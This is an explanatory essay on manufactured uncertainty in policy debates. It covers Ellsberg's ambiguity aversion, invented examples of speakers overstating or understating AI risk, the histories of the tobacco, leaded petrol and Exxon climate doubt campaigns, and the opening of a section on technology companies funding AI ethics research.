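# Manufactured uncertainty in debates about AI risk: how doubt and alarm are used to steer policy

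## Ambiguity, and how it can be made to look larger or smaller

Manufactured uncertainty is doubt that a person or organisation produces or spreads to affect a decision rather than to improve knowledge. Many of the known cases come from public health, where companies facing regulation have attacked the science behind it. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) opens with aspirin. By 1980 four studies had found that children with chickenpox or flu were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome if they took aspirin. The syndrome killed one in three of the children who developed it, and the US Centers for Disease Control alerted doctors. The aspirin makers listed 17 flaws in the studies and insisted on more reliable research. With help from the White House budget office, they delayed a public education programme by two years and compulsory warning labels by four, until 1986.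 Doctors had reported 555 cases in 1980; by 2005 they were reporting a handful a year at most. Tobacco companies and others had already used the same method for decades.

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) now include accusations of the same kind, concerning two sorts of danger. Documented harms are injuries and losses that people attribute to AI systems already in use, such as discrimination by hiring software, harm to young users of chatbots, or lost jobs. Catastrophe means a possible future disaster from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Some critics accuse AI companies of casting doubt on the documented harms. Others accuse people who warn of catastrophe of claiming to know far more than they do. Understanding how doubt affects a choice helps in weighing these accusations, and the usual starting point is a thought experiment from 1961.

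### Two urns

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. The first holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in a proportion that the player does not know. The player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whether they must bet on red or on black.

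No single probability can account for this preference, though it looks like plain prudence. If the player assigns probability *p* to drawing red from the urn with the unknown mix, she must assign 1 − *p* to black, because the urn holds only red and black balls. In the 50–50 urn, both chances are 1/2. If she prefers the 50–50 urn for a bet on red, she must think that *p* is below 1/2. If she also prefers it for a bet on black, 1 − *p* must be below 1/2, so *p* must also be above 1/2, which is impossible. Suspecting a trick doesn't explain the preference either. If she thinks the experimenter has kept red balls out of the unknown urn, she has good reason to avoid it when betting on red, but equally good reason to choose it when betting on black.

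The example troubled theorists because the leading account of rational choice, published by the statistician L. J. Savage in 1954, implied that a rational person acts as if she assigns a definite probability to every event. Ellsberg informally polled colleagues on such choices, with no money at stake. Some answered as the theory required. Others, including Savage, made choices that contradicted it and kept to them even after thinking the theory through again. The pattern also turns up in the laboratory with real money. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) describes an experiment that offered 72 people an even chance of winning €20 by drawing a coloured chip from a bag. Only 39% chose a bag with an unknown mix of colours over one with a known mix.

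Ellsberg concluded that people consider how good the outcomes are, how likely they seem, and how good the information about likelihood is. He called this last factor ambiguity. In the sense that matters for policy, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or disputed, so that a range of them fits the evidence. That range is a single point for the 50–50 urn and runs from 0 to 1 for the other urn. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer options with known odds to options with unknown odds. It differs from disliking risk, since a bet on the 50–50 urn is as risky as a bet can be.

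### Lowering the estimate and widening the range

A campaign of doubt can lower the probability people give to a harm, or it can widen the range of probabilities they think possible. The urns show why these two effects should be kept apart. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a product will cause some serious harm at between 8% and 12%, with 10% in the middle. The maker may persuade people that the chance is 1% or 2%. Or the maker may persuade them that nobody knows, and that anything from 0% to 20% is possible. The middle of that range is still 10%, but the range is five times as wide. The wider range would not change the minds of people who decide by the average alone, but it might sway people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

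Economists can isolate the effect of a wider range of possible probabilities by holding the average constant. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) compares a prize with a known chance of 1/2 to the same prize with a chance that is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. An ambiguity-averse person prefers the known chance.

Michaels and Monforton describe both kinds of campaign. In 1973 the manufacturers of dichlorobenzidine, a chemical used in making dyes, tried to lower the probability by telling the US workplace safety regulator that there was "quite good evidence" that it did not cause cancer in people. Their claim rested largely on never having seen a case, although animal studies had already pointed the other way, and workers at one plant had not been exposed long enough for cancers to show. A 1995 study there found eight times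 the expected risk of bladder cancer among workers who had started after the plant gave up a related chemical, a known carcinogen. The aspirin makers instead drew attention to what the studies had left open. They paid for a public announcement that no medication had been *proven* to cause Reye's syndrome. Someone could accept that statement and still think aspirin the likely cause.

Campaigns to manufacture doubt can lower the public's best guess about a risk or widen the range around it, and formal models can represent either effect. In *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), firms pay for reports that their activity is harmless in order to influence citizens' beliefs, and the government follows public opinion. In a lobbying model titled *Merchants of doubt*, industry-backed groups instead undermine the credibility of the non-governmental organisations that bring scientific findings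 to policymakers. In practice the two effects often occur together, and one well-publicised dissenting study will usually produce both.

Widening the range is often easier than narrowing it. Ellsberg noted that ambiguity tends to be high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and can be high even when information is plentiful, if experts disagree. So a company can increase ambiguity without showing, or even claiming, that its product is safe. It can do this by keeping its own data private, finding small faults in the methods of unwelcome studies, or finding a few scientists who dissent.

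But a wide range often accurately reflects what is known. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, treat it as beyond reasonable doubt that human emissions caused most of the warming of the twentieth century. They are less certain how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. They plot twenty published probability curves for that figure, which agree that less than 1°C is very unlikely but differ considerably at the high end. The modelling groups' disagreement was honest, but someone who cited it as a reason to doubt that people are warming the planet at all would be applying uncertainty about one question to a different one.

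Inflating ambiguity means making the range of credible probabilities look wider than the evidence warrants, and deflating it means making a disputed probability look settled or precise. Deflation gets less attention, perhaps because a precise number looks like good science. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) argues that economists who must have one probability distribution for climate damage can get it only by making largely arbitrary judgements about how to combine rival models. The result may be a useful working assumption, but its users deflate the ambiguity when they present it as something they have measured.

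Both definitions concern the evidence, not motive. A careless journalist can inflate ambiguity without hoping to gain from it, and a lobbyist can voice a doubt that is well founded. Showing that somebody *manufactured* a doubt also requires evidence of their purpose.

### Four moves in arguments about AI

A speaker can exaggerate or understate ambiguity about either documented harms or catastrophe, which gives four possible moves. The examples here are invented.

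Suppose several sound studies agree that a chatbot makes self-harm more common among some teenage users. The company that sells it replies that the science is unsettled and that any restriction must wait for years of further research. This reply exaggerates the ambiguity about a documented harm, as the aspirin makers did. It helps the company if the chatbot stays on sale by default while the regulator does nothing. It would not help if the law kept such products off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe.

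Campaigners and companies can also make ambiguity about documented harms look smaller than it is, and often it is the other side that does this. A union campaigning for a tax on automation announces that AI has destroyed 412,000 jobs. Economists' estimates run from a few tens of thousands to more than a million, because a firm that lays people off seldom has only one reason. The exact figure helps the union because it can go on a placard. A software vendor that advertises a hiring tool as free of bias on the basis of one small audit also understates the ambiguity, but it gains customers by playing the harm down.

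A proposed rule might require developers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A developer might object that nobody can say anything about the odds of catastrophe, that one in two and one in a billion are equally reasonable guesses, and that rules are therefore premature. If test results or expert analysis narrow the range, the developer is exaggerating the ambiguity, and stands to save the cost of the tests. A campaigner for a complete ban could use nearly the same claim to argue that development has to stop because nobody can rule out odds of one in two.

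A charity might understate the ambiguity about catastrophe by telling donors there is a 23% chance of human extinction from AI by 2050. The number is the average of some widely scattered guesses, but the charity presents it as a finding and gains donations. A large developer might also gain from repeating the number if alarm led to licences that smaller rivals could not afford. An investor who wants no rules might gain from putting the chance at exactly zero, which is just as falsely precise.

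Any camp can therefore use either move. Which way a move pushes policy depends on the number the speaker settles on, the default, and who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must show that a product is harmful, or that it is safe, before the default changes. Michaels and Monforton write mostly about industry, but they grant that environmental activists can also exploit uncertainty, by turning precaution into a demand for certainty that a new policy or technology will do no harm.

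The same speaker may also exaggerate the uncertainty about one kind of danger and understate it about the other. A company could call the evidence on teenage users hopelessly unsettled while speaking of catastrophe as an established risk that only a few careful firms can manage. One of its critics could treat every reported injury as proved and dismiss catastrophe as science fiction, as if its probability were known to be zero. Such a combination is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove bad faith. The evidence on the two may really differ, because documented harms leave medical records, court filings and payroll data, while a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no data from which to estimate its frequency. An honest speaker may therefore be confident about one and unsure about the other.

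### Why ambiguity aversion does not settle what a regulator will do

Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, does not by itself determine whether a regulator will act or wait. Ellsberg's player can choose an urn with known 50–50 odds, but a regulator seldom has such an option. Leaving a chatbot on sale exposes its users to a disputed risk. Withdrawing it takes away benefits whose size is also disputed, perhaps from lonely people who were getting some good out of it. A regulator may come to see either course as the safe and familiar one. The choice also depends on the regulator's decision rule. A regulator who judges each option by its worst credible probability may act when the range of credible probabilities is wide, while one who will leave the default only for something better at every credible probability may wait.

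Even a private person spending her own money does not always respond to ambiguity with more precaution. Alary and colleagues distinguish insurance, which pays out after a loss, from what they call self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. Under the conditions they set out, ambiguity aversion raises the demand for insurance and lowers the demand for self-protection. An ambiguity-averse person behaves as if the loss were more likely than her average estimate, which makes insurance more attractive. In the simplest version of their model, self-protection lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points whatever the true odds are, so its benefit does not grow. But its cost weighs more heavily on her, because she must pay it even if the loss happens, when she can least spare the money, and she now gives that outcome more weight. This result depends on the model's assumptions. *The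 impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions* (Berger, 2015) assumes that people make the effort before the uncertainty resolves, and derives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises the demand for both.

It is also unclear how common the aversion is once people stand to lose something. Kocher and colleagues tested 501 people and gave each of them only one type of bet. When the bet was a 10% chance of losing €20, 63% chose the bag with the unknown mix, whereas most people given an even chance of winning chose the known mix. Across the bets with only gains or only losses, between 63% and 78% of people made choices consistent with not caring about ambiguity. The rest did avoid unknown odds when a loss was unlikely, the case most like a rare disaster, but that finding comes from about 25 people. All of them were betting with €20 that the experimenters had given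 them, which is quite different from deciding about a product that millions of people use.

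## Tobacco, leaded fuel and climate change: three campaigns of doubt

The aspirin makers delayed warning labels for four years, but the makers of cigarettes, leaded petrol and fossil fuels kept their campaigns going for decades. Each product stayed on sale for nearly all of the debate, so sellers benefited from every year of further study. The leaded petrol campaign came first, but the tobacco campaign left the fullest record because a US government lawsuit forced the companies to release tens of millions of documents.

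### Tobacco

In mid-December 1953 the heads of almost all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared that their industry might not survive, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded them to fund research rather than avoid it, because research could itself keep doubt alive. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

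On 4 January 1954 the committee placed a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the text, gives the intended audience as 43 million Americans. The companies began with recent "experiments with mice" and called the link between smoking and cancer a theory. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused it. They said they believed their products were harmless and promised to help pay for research into the question. The advertisement could leave readers feeling that the question was far from settled, even if it did not lower their estimate of the danger.

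In 1954 that was partly true. When the US Department of Justice sued the companies in 1999, it alleged that at least five published studies had produced a "categorical understanding" of the link by the end of 1953. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) describes both that allegation and the reply from a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, one of the companies. He denied that the executives at the Plaza had meant to defraud anyone, and said it was reasonable even in the 1960s to call the link unproven. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the case, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally during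 those years while falsely denying it in public. A careful doctor could have called the question open in 1955, but the companies were at fault because they told smokers something different from what they were hearing from their own staff.

After 1964 the companies could no longer rely on scientists to disagree, and some of their employees wrote frankly about producing disagreement themselves. The best-known example is a 1969 Brown & Williamson document that proposed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In the passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author added that a public controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". The author may therefore have believed that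 cigarettes had been unfairly condemned, but the document still treats controversy as something for the company to establish, regardless of what scientists thought.

Three years later Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described almost twenty years of this work in a memo to the institute's president. He called it a holding strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a court opinion that SourceWatch reproduces. In effect, he was describing how to widen the range of credible probabilities. He also listed calls for more objective research as part of the strategy. The industry did pay for research, but company executives and lawyers directed some of it, and Kessler's opinion covers the lawyers' involvement in "special projects" and special accounts.

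The companies later moved on to second-hand smoke. The Department of Justice alleged that they promised independent research while stating in internal papers a goal of keeping "the controversy alive" to delay laws against smoking in public places. A lawyer for Lorillard answered that the company had made an honest judgement about whether the science justified such laws.

The trial began in September 2004, without a jury, and Kessler ruled in August 2006. She found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, had suppressed research and had destroyed documents, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. But the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. It had also sought $280 billion of their past revenue, but in 2005 an appeals court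 held, by two votes to one, that the racketeering law allowed only remedies aimed at future violations. Higher courts upheld much of Kessler's ruling, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. These appeared in 2017 and 2018, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

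### Leaded fuel

In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped petrol engines from knocking, which made more powerful engines possible. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, months before the fuel went on sale, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. An official there proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the makers what they knew, the engineer Thomas Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

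Rosner and Markowitz found this correspondence in government archives and published it in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). They also trace how the industry came to control the first official study. General Motors agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to investigate the fuel, on condition that the bureau gave the press no progress reports. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in their internal letters, in case of leaks. By June 1924 the company had won the right to comment on any manuscript before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for the word "approval" to be added to the contract. The bureau agreed, which gave a private company a veto over the government's research on its own product.

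Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that was making tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 people in the plant suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from overwork. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that the public was in no danger from exhaust fumes. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded fuel anyway. At DuPont's New Jersey plant, more than 300 workers had suffered lead poisoning within two years. The local paper's editor said it had printed nothing about one man's death there because DuPont suppressed such news.

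The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and that month the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of its lead additive. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and a certain means of saving petroleum. He asked whether the country should give it up because some animals died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought lead poisoning would come on so slowly that the fuel would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. He wanted the makers to prove the fuel harmless first.

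Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, offered the conference a different rule. He said that if anyone could show that leaded petrol was an actual hazard to the public, its makers would stop distributing it immediately. Until then, nobody should discard such a valuable material "on the basis of opinion". The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Loeb to explain why the rule suited Ethyl whether or not the fuel was safe. If the fuel proved safe, Ethyl would have been right to sell it, and if it proved harmful, demonstrating the harm would take many years, leaving Ethyl with the profits from those years and the public with the injuries.

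Most of the public health experts at the conference shared Kehoe's view that it was unfair to ban the fuel without firm proof that it hurt people, so he did not have to trick them into accepting it. Some had private doubts. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote to a colleague that he could quite agree that lead had no business in the human body, but he was afraid that progress could not go on under such restrictions.

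The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of seven experts, who spent seven months studying 252 men in Ohio. They compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who used unleaded, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol with 21 who did not. The other 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. But the drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and the committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further studies. Newspapers nevertheless reported that leaded petrol had been found safe, and sales resumed that summer.

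Congress never paid for the studies. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay instead of the public, and the Public Health Service agreed. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. For the next four decades, the industry funded almost all American research on lead and health, most of it through Kehoe. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how Kehoe, with so few people to check his work, found lead in the blood of factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the factory might have contaminated these men, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too, but they were eating from lead-glazed pottery.

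Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, exposed the error. He had been measuring lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth, and lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and found that other researchers' rooms and chemicals contained so much lead that those researchers could not have recognised a truly low reading. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the typical amount of lead in Americans' bodies was far from natural, at about 100 times the preindustrial amount. He estimated that city air held some 2,000 times as much lead as it would without industry. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it because he thought it would show Patterson's ignorance.

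Visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money, and he lectured them on how their product was poisoning people. Afterwards he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and some trustees of his university tried to have him dismissed. Much of this rests on Patterson's own account in a 1992 letter to Needleman. His disagreement with Kehoe is on the public record, because both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers or traffic policemen were breathing in more lead than in 1937, and that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson cited other measurements from Kehoe's own city, Cincinnati, which showed lead in the air increasing.

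Regulators then began to abandon Kehoe's rule. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol to protect health. It read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would publicly support it. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the final rule by five votes to four, accepting that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that injuries had occurred.

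Better evidence of injury came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, published a study of lead in schoolchildren's milk teeth. Children with high levels scored four or five points lower on an IQ test than children with low levels, though none had obvious symptoms of poisoning. In 1991 two psychologists who had been experts for the industry's side in a lawsuit accused him of scientific misconduct, and a university board cleared him the following year. By then American refiners had removed nearly all the lead from petrol. The United States banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

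### Climate change

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's management committee that researchers generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Over the next few years the company fitted an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and its researchers worked on climate models with university colleagues. In November 1982 its environmental affairs office sent managers a primer on the subject. A graph in it showed carbon dioxide passing 400 parts per million by about 2020, with the world roughly 1°C warmer, and both forecasts turned out to be close. The office told managers in the covering letter not to distribute the primer outside the company. *InsideClimate News* published many of these papers in 2015.

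Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, collected all the temperature projections they could find in ExxonMobil's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with observed temperatures. Depending on the test, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. On average, the company's scientists had expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government researchers at the time. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means a perfect forecast and zero means one no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which made global warming front-page news,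 scored between 38% and 66%.

These scores measure how accurate the forecasts proved, not how confident the forecasters were. Exxon's scientists did write about uncertainty, especially over how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but the company's leaders publicly questioned whether warming was happening at all. In October 1997, two months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions, Exxon's chairman Lee Raymond told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. He added that waiting another twenty years before acting would probably make no significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the next century. ExxonMobil has answered the charge of deception by saying that its critics misrepresent well-meant internal debates about policy as a disinformation campaign. That may explain some of the documents,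 but it does not explain Raymond's claim about cooling, which temperature records already contradicted.

Other companies received similar advice and handled it similarly. In 1995, the Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal, car and other firms that opposed limits on emissions, asked its technical advisers for a primer on climate science. The advisers wrote in a draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was well established and undeniable. They also reviewed the best-known sceptics' arguments and found them unconvincing. The coalition removed the passage on the sceptics before circulating the primer. The draft surfaced in a lawsuit, and Andrew Revkin reported on it in the *New York Times* in 2009.

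The American Petroleum Institute's plan of April 1998 is the closest parallel in the climate record to the Brown & Williamson document. A team that included people from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative policy groups drafted it four months after Kyoto. The team wrote that they would have won when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science and when recognising those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. They set this goal before any new research could show whether the uncertainties were growing or shrinking. They proposed to recruit five scientists without a long history in the public debate and train them to talk to journalists. The *New York Times* obtained the draft within weeks. It is uncertain how much of the plan the sponsors went on to pay for, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they did.

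By 2002 the same advice had reached politicians. Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican Party on language, told its candidates in a memo that the scientific debate was closing against them but had not yet closed. He wrote that voters believed scientists disagreed about global warming and would change their views if they came to think the science was settled, so candidates should keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the argument. In 2019 Luntz told a group of senators that he had been wrong about climate change and asked people to stop using the memo.

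The petroleum industry's economists showed far less concern about uncertainty. *Weaponizing Economics* (Franta, 2022) describes a group of consultants, many of them at the firm Charles River Associates, whom the industry hired from the 1990s onwards to estimate the cost of climate policies. According to Franta, they used models that inflated the costs and left out the benefits of avoiding climate damage, and the industry often presented their results to the public as independent. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he said that the country could lose as many as 2.7 million jobs by 2025 if it stayed. The figure came from a study that business groups had commissioned from another consultancy, NERA. NERA responded that the president had used only one of several scenarios it had modelled, and that the study had not tried to estimate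 the benefits of lower emissions.

An economist can reasonably study only the costs of a policy, as long as nobody treats the result as a judgment on the whole policy. But forecasts of jobs and output decades ahead depend on guesses about technology and fuel prices that are at least as uncertain as anything in climate physics. People who considered climate models too uncertain to act on still quoted job forecasts from economic models to the nearest hundred thousand.

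Some people took part in more than one campaign. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) follows a few distinguished American physicists. From 1979, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds give away $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he and two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The institute later questioned the evidence for global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men were driven more by Cold War anti-communism than by money. They saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and attacked the science because they disliked the policies that might follow from it.

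Oreskes and Conway argue that Nierenberg played down the danger of climate change when he chaired the committee that wrote a 1983 National Academy report on climate. His son Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors disputed this in 2010, arguing that the report reflected the views of its expert committee. The disagreement is about one man's motives, but it matters for the general charge of manufacturing doubt, because someone who sincerely fears regulation may voice the same doubt as someone paid by an oil company.

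### How much delay the campaigns caused

Historians agree more about the companies' aims than about how much difference their campaign made. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of tobacco firms at scientific events, states that the industry's disinformation caused "significant delays" in dealing with the harm from smoking. Measuring those delays would require knowing when governments and smokers would have acted without the campaign. Kessler's finding that there was no consensus before 1964 suggests that some of the delay in the 1950s would have happened anyway. People also had other reasons to keep smoking, since nicotine is addictive and cigarette advertising was widespread.

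Cigarette companies now have a reason to say that the campaign had little effect. When smokers with lung cancer sue, the companies argue that everyone always knew smoking was harmful, so anyone who started in 1962 has only himself to blame. The historian Robert Proctor, in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), calls this an attempt to rewrite history. But in 1954, when about nine in ten Americans told Gallup they had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, only about four in ten believed that it did. Someone who had heard the accusation could still think that experts were undecided, which is the impression the Frank Statement was meant to leave.

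Scholars disagree about what held regulators back on leaded petrol. Nriagu credits Kehoe's rule with forestalling controls for nearly four decades. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl lead gas history*, finds that no scientific, court or regulatory challenge had much influence for fifty years, and stresses that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead. Rosner and Markowitz put more weight on the social conditions in which the scientists worked. They argue that experts who thought themselves objective agreed to a quick study because the economy was coming to depend on the car. Even Nriagu calls the outcome of the 1925 conference preordained, given how much money was at stake and how firmly Americans then believed in industrial progress. On that reading, the industry might have won even with a less skilful spokesman than Kehoe.

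The end of leaded petrol is also hard to credit to a single cause. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhausts, do not work with leaded petrol, and carmakers began fitting them to most new American cars in the 1975 model year. Lead would have lost much of its market even if Patterson had stayed in geology. But the converters do not explain why officials went so long without independent health research, which was part of the delay. Kehoe's near-monopoly on that research explains this better.

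The argument over climate policy is more heated. Nathaniel Rich, in *Losing Earth* (2018), writes that the United States nearly committed itself to cutting emissions between 1979 and 1989, before the oil industry had organised much opposition. He blames the failure largely on people's unwillingness to make sacrifices now for the sake of the future. Critics replied that he understated the industry's influence and the Reagan administration's hostility to regulation. Franta argues that the industry's economists played a key part in defeating one policy after another in the 1990s. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Estimates of high costs surely helped to frighten senators, but many also had coal mines or car factories to protect, and objected on principle to a treaty that required nothing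 of China. The vote alone cannot show how many would have voted differently with better estimates.

### Five moves

The same few tactics recur in all three histories, sometimes because people copied them. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites Oreskes and Conway for the view that tobacco created a playbook that others adopted. But Kehoe stated his rule almost thirty years before the Plaza meeting, so copying from tobacco cannot explain every case. Companies with a product already on sale probably also found these tactics for themselves, because they had the same default to protect.

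The most common tactic is to keep the scientific question open. Panzer described it for tobacco, and Luntz recommended it for climate policy. A company can often do this without saying anything false. The evidence on smoking had gaps in 1954, as most evidence does, and the tactic works by encouraging people to treat such gaps as a reason to wait.

When critics must prove harm, uncertainty becomes a reason not to regulate. Kehoe and Henderson looked at the same thin evidence in 1925 and drew opposite conclusions because they placed the burden of proof on different sides. In 1975 J. F. Cole, an advocate for the lead industry, was still arguing that ignorance of lead's effects was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". He had a serious point, since nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe and a regulator who demanded such proof would ban everything.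 But absolute proof of harm is just as hard to provide. In 1976 an appeals court accepted a standard between these two extremes, under which a significant risk was enough to justify regulation.

A company that pays for research can also influence what evidence its critics have. The Ethyl Corporation had its veto over the Bureau of Mines, and the cigarette companies had their research committee. Companies can use this control to play down uncertainty as well as to exaggerate it. By 1966 Kehoe was claiming near certainty that leaded petrol was safe, and few people outside his laboratory had the data to contradict him. Nriagu points out that the industry reassured the public for as long as people believed it, and could then say that nobody yet knew.

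When a company hides what it knows, outsiders are left with a wider range of credible probabilities than insiders have. Exxon's managers could read a forecast of roughly 1°C of warming by 2020, while their chairman told an audience in Beijing that the planet was cooling. Documents prove concealment more directly than they prove the other tactics, because a court or a historian can compare private statements with public ones. Concealment ranges from outright lies to the selective publication of favourable studies, and some forms leave much less evidence than others.

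The last move, opposite to the first, is to present the cost of action as certain. In one speech to the 1925 conference, Howard called tetraethyl lead a certain means of saving petroleum but treated its dangers as uncertain, with some animals dying and some not. The consultants in Franta's history gave exact-looking prices for climate policy while their clients called the climate unpredictable. Tobacco is a weaker example, perhaps because cigarettes are harder to present as essential to civilisation. Someone who hears that the harm is unknown and the cost is known faces something like the choice between Ellsberg's two urns. Her dislike of unknown odds might make her fear the product, but her dislike of a sure loss may count for more, because the advertisers have described leaving the product on sale as the familiar course and regulating it as a sure loss.

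## The charge that the AI industry casts doubt on documented harms

Critics accuse technology companies of reusing several of the five moves from the tobacco, lead and climate campaigns, above all keeping scientific questions open, paying for research and hiding what they know. The best evidence concerns social media, because lawsuits have revealed internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Social media is the closest case to AI chatbots, since teenagers use both, the alleged injuries are similar, and Meta also builds AI models. But documents about Instagram cannot show how OpenAI or any other company has acted with regard to its chatbots, and there is much less evidence about AI itself.

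### Who pays for the research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) work out the comparison with tobacco in detail in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco links who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that, by funding universities, cigarette companies gained a reputation for responsibility, a say in what the universities did, influence over the questions scientists asked, and a supply of sympathetic experts.

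They found signs of all four in computer science. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked at a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services, which heads of AI at big banks helped to run. According to leaked documents, managers at Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult the public relations team on certain topics.

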